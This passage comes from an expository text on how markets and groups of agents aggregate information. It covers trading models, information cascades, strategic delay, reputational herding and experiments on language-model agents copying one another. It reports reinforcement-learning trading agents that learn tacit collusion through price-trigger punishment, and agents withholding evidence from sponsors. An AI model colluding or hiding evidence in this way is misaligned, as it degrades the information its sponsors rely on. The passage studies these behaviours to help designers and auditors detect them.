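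In *Strategic Trading When Agents Forecast the Forecasts of Others*, Foster and Viswanathan (1996) gave each trader its own noisy estimate of the value. The traders trade quickly at first because their estimates overlap, and each wants to trade on the common part before the others do. As the price absorbs that part, the information that remains private is mostly what they disagree about. If the price has settled near the average of two traders' estimates, a trader whose estimate is above it can infer that the other's is below. The two now want to push the price in opposite directions, so each waits for the other to trade first.

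Back, Cao and Willard (2000) solved the continuous-trading version in *Imperfect Competition among Informed Traders*. From some point in the day until just before the close, the price contains less information than it would if a single insider held all the signals. A designer therefore cannot assume that adding informed agents makes every interim price more accurate. Competition speeds the release of shared evidence but can slow the release of evidence that only one agent has.

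### Slow revelation without any waiting

Prices can also be slow to reveal information when nobody is withholding it. Glosten and Milgrom (1985) modelled a market in which traders arrive one at a time and each buys or sells a single unit. No trader gets a second turn, so none can gain by waiting. The market maker still risks dealing with a trader who knows more than it does.

Take an asset that is worth $0 or $100 with equal probability. One trader in five knows which. The rest buy or sell at random, with equal chances. If the asset is worth $100, the next order is a purchase with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If it is worth nothing, the probability is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. By Bayes' rule, a purchase raises the probability of the high value to

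0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6.

A competitive market maker therefore sells at $60 and, by the same reasoning, buys at $40. The $20 gap is the bid-ask spread. At $60 the market maker loses $40 on the 60% of purchases made when the asset is worth $100 and gains $60 on the other 40%, so it breaks even. An uninformed buyer pays $60 for something worth $50 on average, losing $10 because some other traders know more.

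In this example, the spread is $100 times the proportion of informed traders. If all traders were informed, the market maker would sell only at $100 and buy only at $0, so nobody could gain by trading, which is the result of the no-trade theorem.

Each purchase multiplies the odds of the high value by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each sale divides them by 1.5. To be 95% sure that the asset is valuable, the market maker needs eight more purchases than sales. This takes about 40 orders when the asset really is valuable, because every five orders add only one net purchase on average. Every informed trader acts on its signal at its only opportunity, since the quotes already allow for earlier orders, yet the price is slow to reflect what they know. An auditor who sees a price adjust slowly should therefore find out how many of the orders came from informed agents before suspecting those agents of withholding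 information.

### When prices eventually contain everything

Kyle's insider knows the value exactly, but agents in a forecasting market usually each hold only part of the relevant information. Ostrovsky asked when their trading will combine this information. His answer depends on the security (the asset or contract they trade). A security is non-separable if, under some prior, all traders would expect it to be worth the same amount whatever signals they received, even though its true value might differ. Otherwise it is separable.

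Ostrovsky proved that if a security is separable, its price converges in every equilibrium to its expected value given all the traders' signals. This holds for any common prior and any number of traders, both in a market like Kyle's and under the market scoring rule. If a security is non-separable, convergence fails for some prior in some equilibrium.

One security that fails in Ostrovsky's paper has the same structure as the earlier market on whether two fair coins landed differently. That market has four equally likely states, one for each combination of heads and tails. Seeing one coin leaves the odds even, so neither Alice nor Bob wants to trade a contract that costs $0.50 and pays $1, and the price stays at $0.50.

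Many useful contracts are separable. One type pays out in only one state, like the contract on two coins both landing heads. Another pays the sum of the traders' signals. To see why traders cannot agree on a wrong price for a sum, suppose that every trader expects the security X to be worth v, whatever that trader's signal sᵢ is. The error X − v then averages zero for each value of sᵢ, so E[sᵢ(X − v)] = 0. Adding this up over all traders gives E[X(X − v)] = 0. Since E[v(X − v)] is also zero, subtracting it leaves E[(X − v)²] = 0, so X always equals v and the traders have nothing left to learn about its value.

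A sponsor who suspects that a question is non-separable can split it up. In the example, the sponsor could open a contract on each of the four states. Each of these contracts is separable, and their prices together determine the value of the original security.

The proof of the main theorem uses a hypothetical outsider who sees every trade and knows the traders' strategies. The outsider's beliefs must eventually settle. If they settled while the value was still uncertain, then under separability some trader could make a worthwhile profit in every late round by moving the price. A trader that kept passing up this profit would not be maximizing its payoff, so this cannot happen in equilibrium.

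This argument doesn't limit how long the traders take. Ostrovsky's model fits an endless series of rounds into a fixed period, at one-half, three-quarters, seven-eighths of the way through and so on, and the price only has to be right in the limit. Kyle's continuous market also ends with a correct price, but halfway through trading, the price still lacks half the insider's information. Ostrovsky cites a stronger result by Dimitrov and Sami that, in the market scoring rule with independent signals and endless rounds, no equilibrium guarantees that the traders will resolve all the uncertainty after any finite number of reports, because they always have a later turn to save information for. A theorem about the limit therefore gives little assurance to a sponsor who acts on interim prices.

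Small changes in traders' private information can also destroy separability, as Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024) point out. They propose letting traders buy additional signals as a remedy. The theorem also assumes that traders can work out what others' trades imply. In Galanis's *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), language-model traders managed this in simple separable markets but not in the hardest one.

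### Learning agents that stop competing

The race between informed traders depends on each of them taking profits before its rivals do. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) tested whether software agents would learn to race. They put two reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error from rewards, into a modified version of Kyle's market. Each period brought a new asset whose value both agents knew. Each agent kept a table of how well different order sizes had paid in different situations. It experimented often at first and later nearly always chose the order with the best record. Its choice could depend on the current asset's value and the previous period's value and price. The agents could not communicate and were not programmed to cooperate.

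This market differed from Kyle's in two ways. Some investors bought when the price fell below its long-run average and sold when it rose above it, regardless of the news. The market makers also aimed to limit their holdings as well as set accurate prices.

Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions in each setting, each lasting until neither agent had changed its strategy for a million periods. They measured profits on a scale from 0, for traders who compete, to 1, for a perfect cartel. When there was little noise trading and investors who ignored the news had a strong presence, the agents averaged about 0.75 and earned about 10% more than competing traders.

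A modest rise in profit can mean a larger loss of accuracy. In that setting the price impact of a share was nearly fixed, so two competing traders would on average move the price two-thirds of the way to the true value, and a cartel would move it halfway. If the agents traded in proportion to the mispricing, a score of 0.75 implies they moved it about 58% of the way. That leaves an error of 42% of the gap, a quarter larger than the 33% left under competition.

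The agents sustained these profits with a price-trigger strategy. Both placed small orders as long as the last price had moved moderately. If it had moved a lot, which suggested that someone had traded heavily, both placed large orders and reduced each other's profits. Dou and colleagues tested this by adding an unexpected noise order after the agents had finished learning. When the extra order was 0.25% of an agent's usual order, the agents did not react. When it was 2.5%, 11.5% or 15%, they traded more heavily in the next period, by similar amounts in all three cases, and somewhat more heavily in the one after. When the researchers hid the previous price from the agents, the excess profit disappeared.

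When there was a lot of noise trading, the agents again earned more than they would have by competing, but for a different reason. They wrongly learned to avoid large orders, which are the most exposed to noise. If an agent places a large order and the noise traders happen to order in the same direction, the price moves against it and it loses heavily. It then rates large orders as a bad choice and rarely tries them again, so its estimate stays wrong. A lucky large order also distorts the estimate, but the agent repeats the order and soon learns its true value. Dou and colleagues forced one agent to trade heavily for a single period in this setting. The other agent lost money but did not respond, which shows that no threat of punishment was holding the agents back.

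By either route, higher excess profits came with less informative prices and more mispricing. Prices generally became more accurate as Dou and colleagues raised the number of agents from two to nine, in both the low-noise and the high-noise setting. They warn that limiting the agents' memory may prevent price-trigger strategies but worsen the agents' mistaken avoidance of large orders.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to Dou and colleagues' use of the word "collusion", arguing that it means a secret agreement and that they themselves deny any agreement, communication or intent. Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour, as traders earning more than they would under competition when each could gain briefly, at the others' expense, by trading more aggressively. They acknowledge that some earlier researchers would not apply the word to profits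 that come from a learning error. The dispute matters for legal blame, but either way a sponsor who relies on the price gets a less accurate one.

These agents learned from tables of past rewards and needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle, so language models may not behave the same way. Still, the simulations show that an auditor cannot rule out coordinated withholding just because the agents never exchanged a message. Hiding past prices worked in the low-noise setting, but in a forecasting market it would deprive agents of useful information. Each simulated asset lasted one period, so the previous price contained no news about the next asset. In a market on a single question, agents use past prices to learn from one another's evidence.

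## When agents copy earlier decisions or wait for others to move

When agents see earlier choices but not the evidence behind them, the group can stop learning after two or three decisions, even though everyone is honest and wants to be right. Many decisions carry this risk because they allow only a few choices, as when a panel of agents votes on whether a product will launch on time, or investors each fund a project or turn it down. A price or a probability can move by any amount, so each trade or report can pass on a little evidence.

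### How a cascade starts

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, discovered this independently. The second paper's model applies to the launch example. The launch is equally likely to be on time or late. Each agent has a private signal that is right 70% of the time, with independent errors. The agents each vote once, in a fixed order, and each earns a reward if its own vote is right. Each agent sees all earlier votes but not the other agents' signals. An agent that finds the two outcomes equally likely tosses a coin.

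Alice votes first and follows her signal, so her vote reveals it. Suppose she votes "on time". If Bob's signal is also favourable, he votes the same way. If it is unfavourable, the two signals cancel out and he tosses a coin.

Carol now sees two votes for "on time". She knows that Alice's signal was favourable and that Bob's probably was. If the launch will be on time, the chance of seeing these two votes is

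0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.595,

and if it will be late, the chance is 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.195. By Bayes' rule, the two votes raise the probability of an on-time launch to 0.595/(0.595 + 0.195) = 0.753. An unfavourable signal of Carol's own would lower it only to 0.567, so she votes "on time" whatever her signal.

Dan can work out that Carol would have voted this way whatever her own signal was, so he learns nothing from her vote. He is in the same position she was, and he copies the earlier votes too, as does everyone after him. This is an information cascade, in which agents rationally ignore their own signals and copy earlier decisions.

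If Alice and Bob had voted differently from each other, their votes would have cancelled out and Carol would have been in the same position as Alice. Each new pair of voters therefore starts a cascade with probability 0.79, and the chance that none has started after ten votes is 0.21⁵, or about 1 in 2,450. Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025) prove in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents* that language-model agents that update by Bayes' rule also form cascades.

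### What later agents lose

When a pair of agents starts a cascade, the cascade is right with probability 0.595/0.79, or 75.3%. For signals that are right with probability p, the general formula is p(p + 1)/(2(1 − p + p²)). The thousandth agent is therefore right 75.3% of the time, only slightly better than the 70% it could have achieved using its own signal alone. The table compares this with the accuracy agents could achieve if they saw all the earlier signals and followed the majority.

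| Position in the sequence | Right, seeing earlier votes only | Right, seeing earlier signals |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3rd | 74.2% | 78.4% |
| 5th | 75.1% | 83.7% |
| 11th | 75.3% | 92.2% |
| 21st | 75.3% | 97.4% |

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey, shows that votes alone in this model always produce less than half of the improvement that pooled signals would bring. Here they produce about 18%.

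The exact figure depends on how undecided agents choose. If they followed their own signals instead of tossing a coin, two matching votes would reveal two matching signals, and the eventual cascade would be right 84.5% of the time. A little overconfidence can therefore help a group, because an agent that overrates its own signal reveals it when a better-calibrated agent might not.

Better evidence can make a group less accurate for a similar reason. Suppose everyone knows that Alice's signal is right 71% of the time and all the others are right 70% of the time. Bob then does best to copy Alice even when his own signal disagrees, and so does everyone after him. The group is right 71% of the time, four percentage points less often than when Alice's signal was no better than the rest. Publishing a 71% signal before the first vote would have the same effect. To guard against this, judges of the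 Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted from least to most senior, according to Bikhchandani and colleagues' survey.

Cascades are also fragile. After a thousand votes for "on time", an outsider should still put the probability of "on time" at 0.753, because only the votes that started the cascade carried any information. If the sponsor then publishes one unfavourable test result that is right 70% of the time, the probability drops to 0.567. The next agent's own signal then decides its vote, so the vote becomes informative again. A sponsor that sees a long run of agreement should therefore ask how many voters would have voted differently on their own evidence.

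### Why a cascade is not withholding

An auditor could easily mistake Carol for a strategic agent, because she has evidence that the group lacks and her vote does not reveal it. But her reward depends only on her own vote, so she gains nothing by keeping the evidence from Dan. She can reveal it on the ballot only by voting "late", which would cut her chance of being right from 56.7% to 43.3%.

A sponsor can discourage withholding by changing what agents earn from a late or vague report, but that will not end a cascade if the agents were not trying to hide anything and could express only two opinions. An auditor can try to tell the two cases apart by asking agents for their evidence after they have acted. Carol has no reason to refuse, but a trader saving its evidence for a later trade does.

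### Reports and prices that keep evidence flowing

The most direct remedy is to ask agents for their beliefs instead of their choices. After two honest reports based on favourable signals, Carol would report 0.93 if her own signal were favourable and 0.70 if it were not. Dan could therefore infer her signal from her report, and a group that kept reporting this way would reach the accuracies in the right-hand column of the table. A sponsor that needs votes can instead keep them hidden until everyone has voted, so that nobody can copy.

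Reports have to be fine-grained enough to reflect the evidence, and adding an "unsure" option to a coarse scale can make a group less accurate. In an example from Bikhchandani and colleagues' survey, agents choose from evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1, and their penalty is the squared distance from the outcome, which is either 0 or 1. With signals that are right 70% of the time and a choice of 0, 0.5 or 1, the first agent always picks 0.5, because its expected penalty is then 0.25 instead of 0.3. This choice reveals nothing about its signal, so everyone after it picks 0.5 too, and the typical error (the root of the average squared error) stays at 0.5. With only 0 and 1 to choose from, the error would settle at 0.39 if undecided agents followed their own signals.

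Five options bring the error below 0.2. Weaker evidence requires a much finer scale. If signals are right only 51% of the time, 49 options do no better than three, because the first agent's belief still rounds to 0.5. A sponsor that asks for forecasts to the nearest five percentage points can lose evidence in the same way.

A fine scale of possible answers doesn't prevent copying either if only an exact answer earns anything. In Banerjee's model, the right answer is some number between 0 and 1. Some agents receive a number that is either exactly right or pure noise, without knowing which, and the rest receive nothing. Suppose the first two agents both pick 0.37. The second may have received nothing and copied the first, or may have received 0.37 independently, which would happen only if 0.37 were correct. That possibility is enough to persuade a third agent to drop its own number and pick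 0.37. A compromise between the two numbers would hint at the third agent's evidence, but the agent has no reason to report one because it would earn nothing.

Two other remedies can fail. According to the survey, a wrong cascade can last forever even if each agent also sees the previous agent's signal. It can also last if everyone sees how earlier choices turned out, because the group may settle on an acceptable option without ever trying a better one. The group does eventually settle on the right answer if there is always some chance that the next agent has a signal strong enough to outweigh all the earlier decisions, but this may take a very long time.

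Prices can prevent cascades even though each trader only buys or sells. In the voting example, a correct vote for "on time" earns the same reward however many agents have already chosen it. Suppose agents instead trade a contract that pays $1 if the launch is on time, and a market maker sets the price at the probability implied by past trades, ignoring the bid-ask spread. If Alice buys, the price rises to $0.70. Bob then values the contract at $0.845 with a favourable signal and $0.50 with an unfavourable one, so he buys in the first case and sells in the second. If he buys, the price rises to $0.845. If Carol then gets an unfavourable signal, she values the contract at $0.70 and sells. Each trader can profit only from its own evidence because the price already includes the earlier evidence.

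Avery and Zemsky (1998), in *Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, prove that prices prevent herding when traders have private information only about how a shock affects the asset's value. Herding becomes possible when the market maker is also unsure whether a shock has happened at all. The market maker then moves the price cautiously, because there may be no news. Traders who know that there is news learn more from each trade than the market maker does, and some may buy as the price rises even though their own signal is unfavourable. This need not distort the price much, because the market maker discounts trades made during herding. If the market maker is also unsure how well informed the traders are, it may mistake copying for new evidence, and the price can end up far from the asset's true value for a while. A sponsor that relies on a price to stop cascades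 should therefore publish, where it can, when new evidence arrived and how reliable the agents' sources are.

### When agents choose the moment to act

So far the order of moves has been fixed. If agents can choose when to act, each may prefer to wait and see what the others do. In *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*, Chamley and Gale (1994) analyse this problem for investors whose returns depend on the state of the world but not on one another's actions.

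In a two-firm version of Chamley and Gale's model, the economy is equally likely to be recovering or not. Each firm finds an investment opportunity with probability 0.7 in a recovery and 0.3 otherwise, and only that firm knows whether it has found one. Investing costs $60 and returns $100 in a recovery but nothing otherwise. A firm that finds an opportunity raises its estimate of the probability of a recovery to 0.7, so investing immediately earns $10 on average. The discount factor is 0.9, meaning that a payoff keeps 90% of its value if it arrives one round later.

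Suppose each firm expects the other to invest immediately if it can. A firm that waits will see the other invest with probability 0.58. If it does, the probability of a recovery is 0.845, and investing would earn $24.50. If the other firm does nothing, the waiting firm can stay out. Waiting is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.58 × $24.50, or about $12.80. This is more than the $10 from investing immediately, so both firms would rather wait. But if each expects the other to wait, neither learns anything by waiting. Waiting is then worth only $9, so both would rather invest immediately.

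In the symmetric equilibrium, each firm with an opportunity invests immediately with probability 0.78. Waiting is then worth $10, the same as investing immediately. The firms earn no more than they would if they could not observe each other, because the loss from delay cancels the whole gain from learning.

If both firms have opportunities, there is about a 5% chance that both wait. Each then takes the other's inaction as a bad sign and lowers its estimate of the chance of a recovery from 70% to 58%. That is just below the 60% it needs to break even, so neither firm ever invests. If they had pooled their information, they would have put the chance at 84.5%.

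Chamley and Gale find that when there are many firms, a trickle of early investment is followed by either a surge or a collapse. Beyond a certain point, adding firms increases the number that wait but does not make information arrive faster. Numerous, patient firms almost never invest in a bad state, but they may fail to invest in a good one. When the time between rounds is very short, the game ends quickly and herding can cause investment to collapse. Longer rounds remove that risk.

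These firms wait because an investment is irreversible and they might avoid a mistake by seeing what others do first. A trader whose evidence becomes more valuable once a rival has reported waits for a different reason. A forecasting agent has the same motive as the firms if its sponsor scores only its first answer, but not if it can revise its forecast without penalty.

Returns may also change over time. Peck and Yang (2009), in *Investment Cycles, Strategic Delay, and Self-Reversing Cascades*, compare such an economy with and without the option to wait. They find that the option shortens the cascades in which everyone invests but lengthens recessions, so agents make fewer bad investments but miss more good ones.

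### What a delay tells the others

In Chamley and Gale's model, inaction is bad news because only firms with good news can act. In Zhang (1997), *Strategic Delay and the Onset of Investment Cascades*, a long delay instead shows that no agent has a very accurate signal. Agents choose between two investments. Their signals differ in accuracy, and each agent knows only the accuracy of its own. An agent with a more accurate signal has less to learn from others, so it acts sooner. When the best-informed agent moves, all the others copy it immediately.

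That burst of activity is based on a single signal. Suppose the first agent's signal is right 80% of the time and two other agents have contrary signals that are each right 75% of the time. The three signals together give the first agent's choice only a 31% chance of being right. But each of the other two agents compares only its own signal with the first agent's, so its best choice is to follow the first agent.

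Cartwright (2015), in *Strategic delay and information cascades*, corrects part of this result. Agents still delay strategically in the revised equilibrium, but the cascade occurs only if the cost of investing is relatively extreme. The prediction that agents will wait for the best informed to act is therefore more robust than the prediction that the rest will then all copy them.

Agents can also act close together without losing any evidence. In Gul and Lundholm (1995), *Endogenous Timing and the Clustering of Agents' Decisions*, agents may report any number, and waiting lowers their payoff. Suppose two agents each see a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and each has to forecast the sum. Waiting lowers the payoff more for the agent with the higher number, so that agent reports first. If its number is 0.8 and the other agent hasn't yet reported, it knows the other's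 number must be lower, with an average of 0.4, so it forecasts 1.2 instead of 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3. The second agent infers the 0.8 from this forecast and, if its own number is 0.3, immediately forecasts the correct sum, 1.1.

On average, the clue from the delay brings the first forecast closer to the second. An observer could mistake the two similar, nearly simultaneous forecasts for a cascade, although both agents have used their own evidence and the second has used all of it. With more than two agents, only the last two cluster in time in this model, according to Bikhchandani and colleagues' survey. Similar timing is therefore weak evidence of copying. An auditor learns more by checking whether different private evidence would have changed an agent's report.

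Waiting times are often hard to interpret. In a model by Wagner (2018), the time an agent is willing to wait for someone else to invest is only a noisy signal of what the agent knows. To infer anything from a missing report, a sponsor has to know why other agents report early. Silence might mean bad news, weak evidence or a moderate estimate, or only that a software agent was slow to run.

### Hiding dissent to look competent

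An agent may also copy because it cares what others think of its ability. In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Scharfstein and Stein (1990) study managers who disregard good evidence of their own and follow earlier investment decisions to protect their reputations in the labour market. This behaviour is rational for the managers, although it is wasteful for everyone else.

In their model, a manager is either "smart", with an informative signal, or "dumb", with a signal that is only noise, and does not know which. Employers judge each manager by comparing the decision with how the investment turns out. Suppose half of all managers are smart, and signals are right 90% of the time for smart managers and 50% for dumb ones. A randomly chosen manager's signal is then right 70% of the time. If employers believe that managers follow their signals, they will put the chance that a manager is smart at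 64% (0.45/0.70) after a correct decision and 17% (0.05/0.30) after a wrong one.

Suppose the investment starts with a 60% chance of success, and the first manager invests on a favourable signal, but the second manager's signal is unfavourable. The two signals cancel out, so the chance of success is 60% again. If the second manager invests, the expected reputation is 0.6 × 64% + 0.4 × 17% = 45%. An honest refusal would give an expected reputation of 36%. The second manager therefore invests with either signal. Employers who understand this learn nothing from the decision and leave their estimate of the second manager at 50%.

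So far the second manager has acted as a Carol would, but the two differ when the costs of error are unequal. If success earns the firm $1 million and failure costs it $2 million, an investment with a 60% chance of success loses $200,000 on average. An owner who had seen both signals would refuse to invest. The manager still invests, because the manager's reputation depends on being right, not on how much money is at stake. This is withholding in the full sense, since the manager has evidence the owner would want and gains by hiding it.

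Scharfstein and Stein argued that such herding requires smart managers to make correlated errors. Two managers who disagree then look less likely to be smart, while two who are wrong together can blame bad luck. In a comment on their paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) show that herding can occur with independent errors, as in the calculation above. Correlation matters when the investment starts with exactly even odds, because without it the second manager in the example would be indifferent between the two choices. They also prove that reputational herding is certain to begin if enough managers decide in sequence.

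Rewarding agreement produces copying more directly. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, gave experimental participants an incentive to conform to others' reports and observed substantial cascades. An operator that promotes or retains forecasting agents partly because they agree with a consensus creates a similar incentive, perhaps unintentionally.

### How people behave in cascade experiments

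Anderson and Holt (1997) tested the basic model in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*. The experimenters randomly chose one of two urns, one holding two light balls and one dark ball, the other holding one light and two dark. Participants took turns privately seeing one ball from the chosen urn, then publicly guessing which urn it came from. The ball's color pointed to the right urn two-thirds of the time, and participants earned money for correct guesses. In 56 rounds, the early guesses were lopsided enough that a later participant whose ball pointed to the other urn should have ignored it. Cascades formed in 41 of those rounds, or 73%.

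People copy others less readily than the theory predicts. In *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, Weizsäcker (2010) combined data from 13 cascade experiments and used it to estimate how often copying led to the right choice in a given situation. When these estimates favored contradicting their own signal, participants did so in only 44% of cases. On average, they abandoned their signal only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded two to one, although anything better than even odds should have been enough.

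Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment on Weizsäcker's paper, argue that his method overstates the bias. Weizsäcker estimated the accuracy of the signals from the balls that participants happened to draw, although the experimenters had told participants the true accuracy. Errors in these estimates can make sensible players look stubborn. When Ziegelmeyer and colleagues simulated players who had correct beliefs and made occasional mistakes, the players contradicted their signals in 88% of the cases where they should have, but Weizsäcker's measure put the figure at 61%.

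They repeated the analysis with the true accuracies on 30,683 decisions by 2,948 participants, in a dataset that largely overlapped with Weizsäcker's. Participants now made the right choice in 60% of the cases where they should have contradicted their signal, compared with 92% where they should have followed it. Half of them abandoned their signal when it had a 61% chance of being wrong, down from 68% in Weizsäcker's analysis. Participants earned 87% of the best possible payoff when they should have copied and 93% when they should not have. The bias towards one's own evidence is therefore real, but it reduces one's own earnings fairly little.

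Reluctance to go against one's own signal can also benefit the group. In the launch example, if Carol's signal is unfavourable, there is a 56.7% chance that it is wrong. This is below the 61% at which half of the participants switched, so a typical person in her place would probably vote "late", and Dan would learn something from the vote. A designer who replaces human forecasters with agents that calculate more exactly may therefore get better individual decisions but less information from each one.

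## How language-model agents respond to each other's answers

Language models react inconsistently to other agents' decisions. In one recent experiment they followed the crowd much more than people do, and in another they almost ignored it. A designer needs to know which case the planned task resembles before deciding what agents should see of each other.

### Songs with visible popularity counts

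*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 168,480 agents recommended songs. The experiment was adapted from Music Lab (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006), in which people chose unfamiliar songs to download, with or without seeing how often others had downloaded them. It used 13 language models and 48 newly generated songs, which were unlikely to be in the models' training data. Each agent had a persona with an age, a country and favourite genres. The agent saw the 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend.

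For each model, 1,440 agents chose songs without any information about the others, which provides a baseline for the model's choices. The rest acted one after another in 16 separate "worlds" of 720 agents each. In eight worlds, they saw how many recommendations each song had received so far, with the titles in random order. In the other eight, they saw the same kind of counts, but with the most recommended songs at the top of the list.

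Seeing counts moved every model's recommendations away from the ones it made independently. The average divergence, measured by relative entropy, was about nine times that of the people in Music Lab when agents saw only counts, and about four times when popular songs were also listed first. These ratios are rough because people listened to the songs, downloaded them and chose how many to try. Hashemi and colleagues treat the comparison with people as only qualitative.

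The table shows how strongly a song's popularity correlated with its appeal to independent agents, and how strongly later agents' choices correlated with those of the first 30 agents in the same world. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.

| | Counts only: appeal | Counts only: first 30 | Ranked list: appeal | Ranked list: first 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
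| Five reasoning models (average) | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Eight other models (average) | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

The gap between the two correlations is better evidence of copying than a high correlation with the first 30 agents, because early and late agents share the same tastes and could agree without copying. With a ranked list, the gap averaged 0.19 for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and 0.60 for the others. For Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, the other 690 agents in each world repeated almost exactly what the first 30 happened to recommend.

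People also copied each other, but in 15 of the 16 Music Lab worlds, their choices were closer to independent tastes in the second half than in the first. The models showed no consistent shift of this kind, and with ranked lists their average change was close to zero. Such a shift might still have appeared in a run of more than 720 agents.

More capable models diverged less. The rank correlation between a model's score on a general capability index and its divergence was −0.85 with ranked lists and −0.55 with counts only, and GPT-5 came close to the human level with ranked lists. If this trend holds, the stronger models released since should diverge even less. But lower susceptibility did not ensure that a group recovered from a bad start.

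The problem arose partly because agents could recommend only songs they had chosen to read. When the researchers let each agent read 12 songs instead of four, both the divergence and the differences between worlds shrank. A designer who has to show agents how popular each option is can therefore reduce these effects by making agents examine more of the options.

### Trading on a signal of known accuracy

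In the Federal Reserve working paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) found much less copying. They repeated a trading experiment by Cipriani and Guarino (2009), replacing the original 32 finance professionals in London with four language models. An asset is worth 0 or 100 with equal probability. Each trader can receive a private signal that is right 70% of the time. Before learning the signal, each trader states what it would do at the current price if the signal were good and if it were bad. A trader that would buy in both cases, or sell in both, is ignoring its signal.

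In the first version, the price fully reflects earlier trades, so traders do best by following their own signals. The models followed theirs in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%. The models made the same trade whichever signal they received in 9% of decisions, compared with 19% for the professionals, and in those cases the models always traded against the crowd.

In the second version, as in Avery and Zemsky's model, the market maker is unsure whether there is any news, so following the crowd is sometimes profitable. The language models still followed their own signals in 97% of decisions, compared with 51% for the professionals. In the third version, the price never moves, as in the basic cascade model, and the language models followed their own signals more than 99% of the time.

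Hansen and Lee call this behaviour rational, but in the last two versions copying would have earned more in 37% and 38% of the models' decisions. For example, suppose the price is fixed at 50, two traders have bought on good signals and a third has a bad one. The asset is now worth 70 on average, so the third trader should buy. The models nearly always sold in such cases, for an expected loss of 20.

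The agents' written explanations suggest why. In about 63% of them, the model had calculated the asset's value from its own signal alone, as 70 or 30. One agent with a bad signal was willing to buy at 15.52 because it valued the asset at 30. But the price was low because other traders had sold. Given the evidence from those sales, the asset was worth only about 7 to a trader with a bad signal.

The models herded more when given guidance. Hansen and Lee present this guidance as steering the models towards maximum profit, but it told them outright whenever following the herd was the best move. With it, the models herded in 47% of decisions in the second version, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15.0 units of the experiment's currency. One of the four models, Amazon's Nova Pro, still never herded in that version. Simply giving the models the role of a profit-maximising trader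 changed very little, so they did not work out for themselves when herding was best.

The agents also sometimes mishandled their own signals. When the researchers made red the good signal and green the bad one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision backwards, although the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected.

### Why the two results differ

A trader in this market knows how accurate its signal is and can calculate what each choice will earn. Choosing a song has no right answer, and before opening a song an agent sees only its title and number of recommendations. Since the agents had to decide what to recommend to others, considering what others had recommended was not clearly a mistake. The experiments also used different models and crowds of very different sizes. A trader saw at most seven earlier trades, while a song could collect hundreds of recommendations.

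*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) tested 23 models on questions that have right answers. Each model answered alone, then answered again after reading scripted answers that disagreed with its own and were presented as coming from other models. When four peers all gave the same wrong answer, the models adopted it in place of their own correct one in 23% of cases on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The figure was 55% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and 71% on SimpleQA, which tests recall of facts.

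Models seem to copy answers when they cannot check them themselves. This explains copying better than the lack of a right answer, which cannot be the whole explanation. Across the 57 subjects in MMLU, models copied much less in subjects where they were more accurate (r = −0.92). Some of this copying is sensible, since a model has little reason to defend a guess. But of the answers that models kept when one peer contradicted them, they gave up 15% on MMLU and 34% on GPQA when four peers contradicted them.

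A researcher could test the explanations by running both tasks on the same models and changing one feature at a time. In the fixed-price market, the signal could be a document whose reliability the agent has to judge, instead of a colour that is right 70% of the time. If the models then began to copy others, the known accuracy had kept them to their own signals. In the song task, the researcher could ask the models which songs the independent agents liked best and score their answers. If the counts still influenced the models, the lack of a right answer was not the cause. Showing traders a running total of purchases and sales, instead of a list of trades, would test the effect of presentation. As in the trading experiment, each agent should answer once with favourable private evidence and once with unfavourable.

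Until someone runs such a test, it is safer to expect agents in a forecasting group to copy each other's answers, because they mostly work from news reports and documents of uncertain reliability and cannot look up the answer.

### Collecting first answers independently

The simplest precaution is to collect every agent's answer before showing it anyone else's. Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, had agents with four different roles judge 5,760 invented credit applications. When the agents decided in a chain, each seeing the earlier opinions, the approval rate was lowest with the risk manager first and highest with the data scientist first. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the size of this effect, but the smallest is a range of 14 percentage points for a large model. The effect disappeared when the agents voted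 independently.

Independent votes still have to be combined sensibly. In this experiment another copy of the model acted as judge, and the smallest model judged so badly that it approved about 98% of applicants. A sponsor that collects probabilities can average them instead of using a judge.

Bajaj and colleagues also argue that larger models are more prone to cascades, which seems to contradict the song experiment. Their evidence is that agents built on large models agreed more than 99.9% of the time in a chain and almost never corrected an error. But instances of one model reading the same application may agree without copying each other, so a high rate of agreement does not establish a cascade. Hussain and Nielbo found no relation between a model's size and how often it copied, but models that answered the multiple-choice questions more accurately copied less.

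### Errors that agents share without any contact

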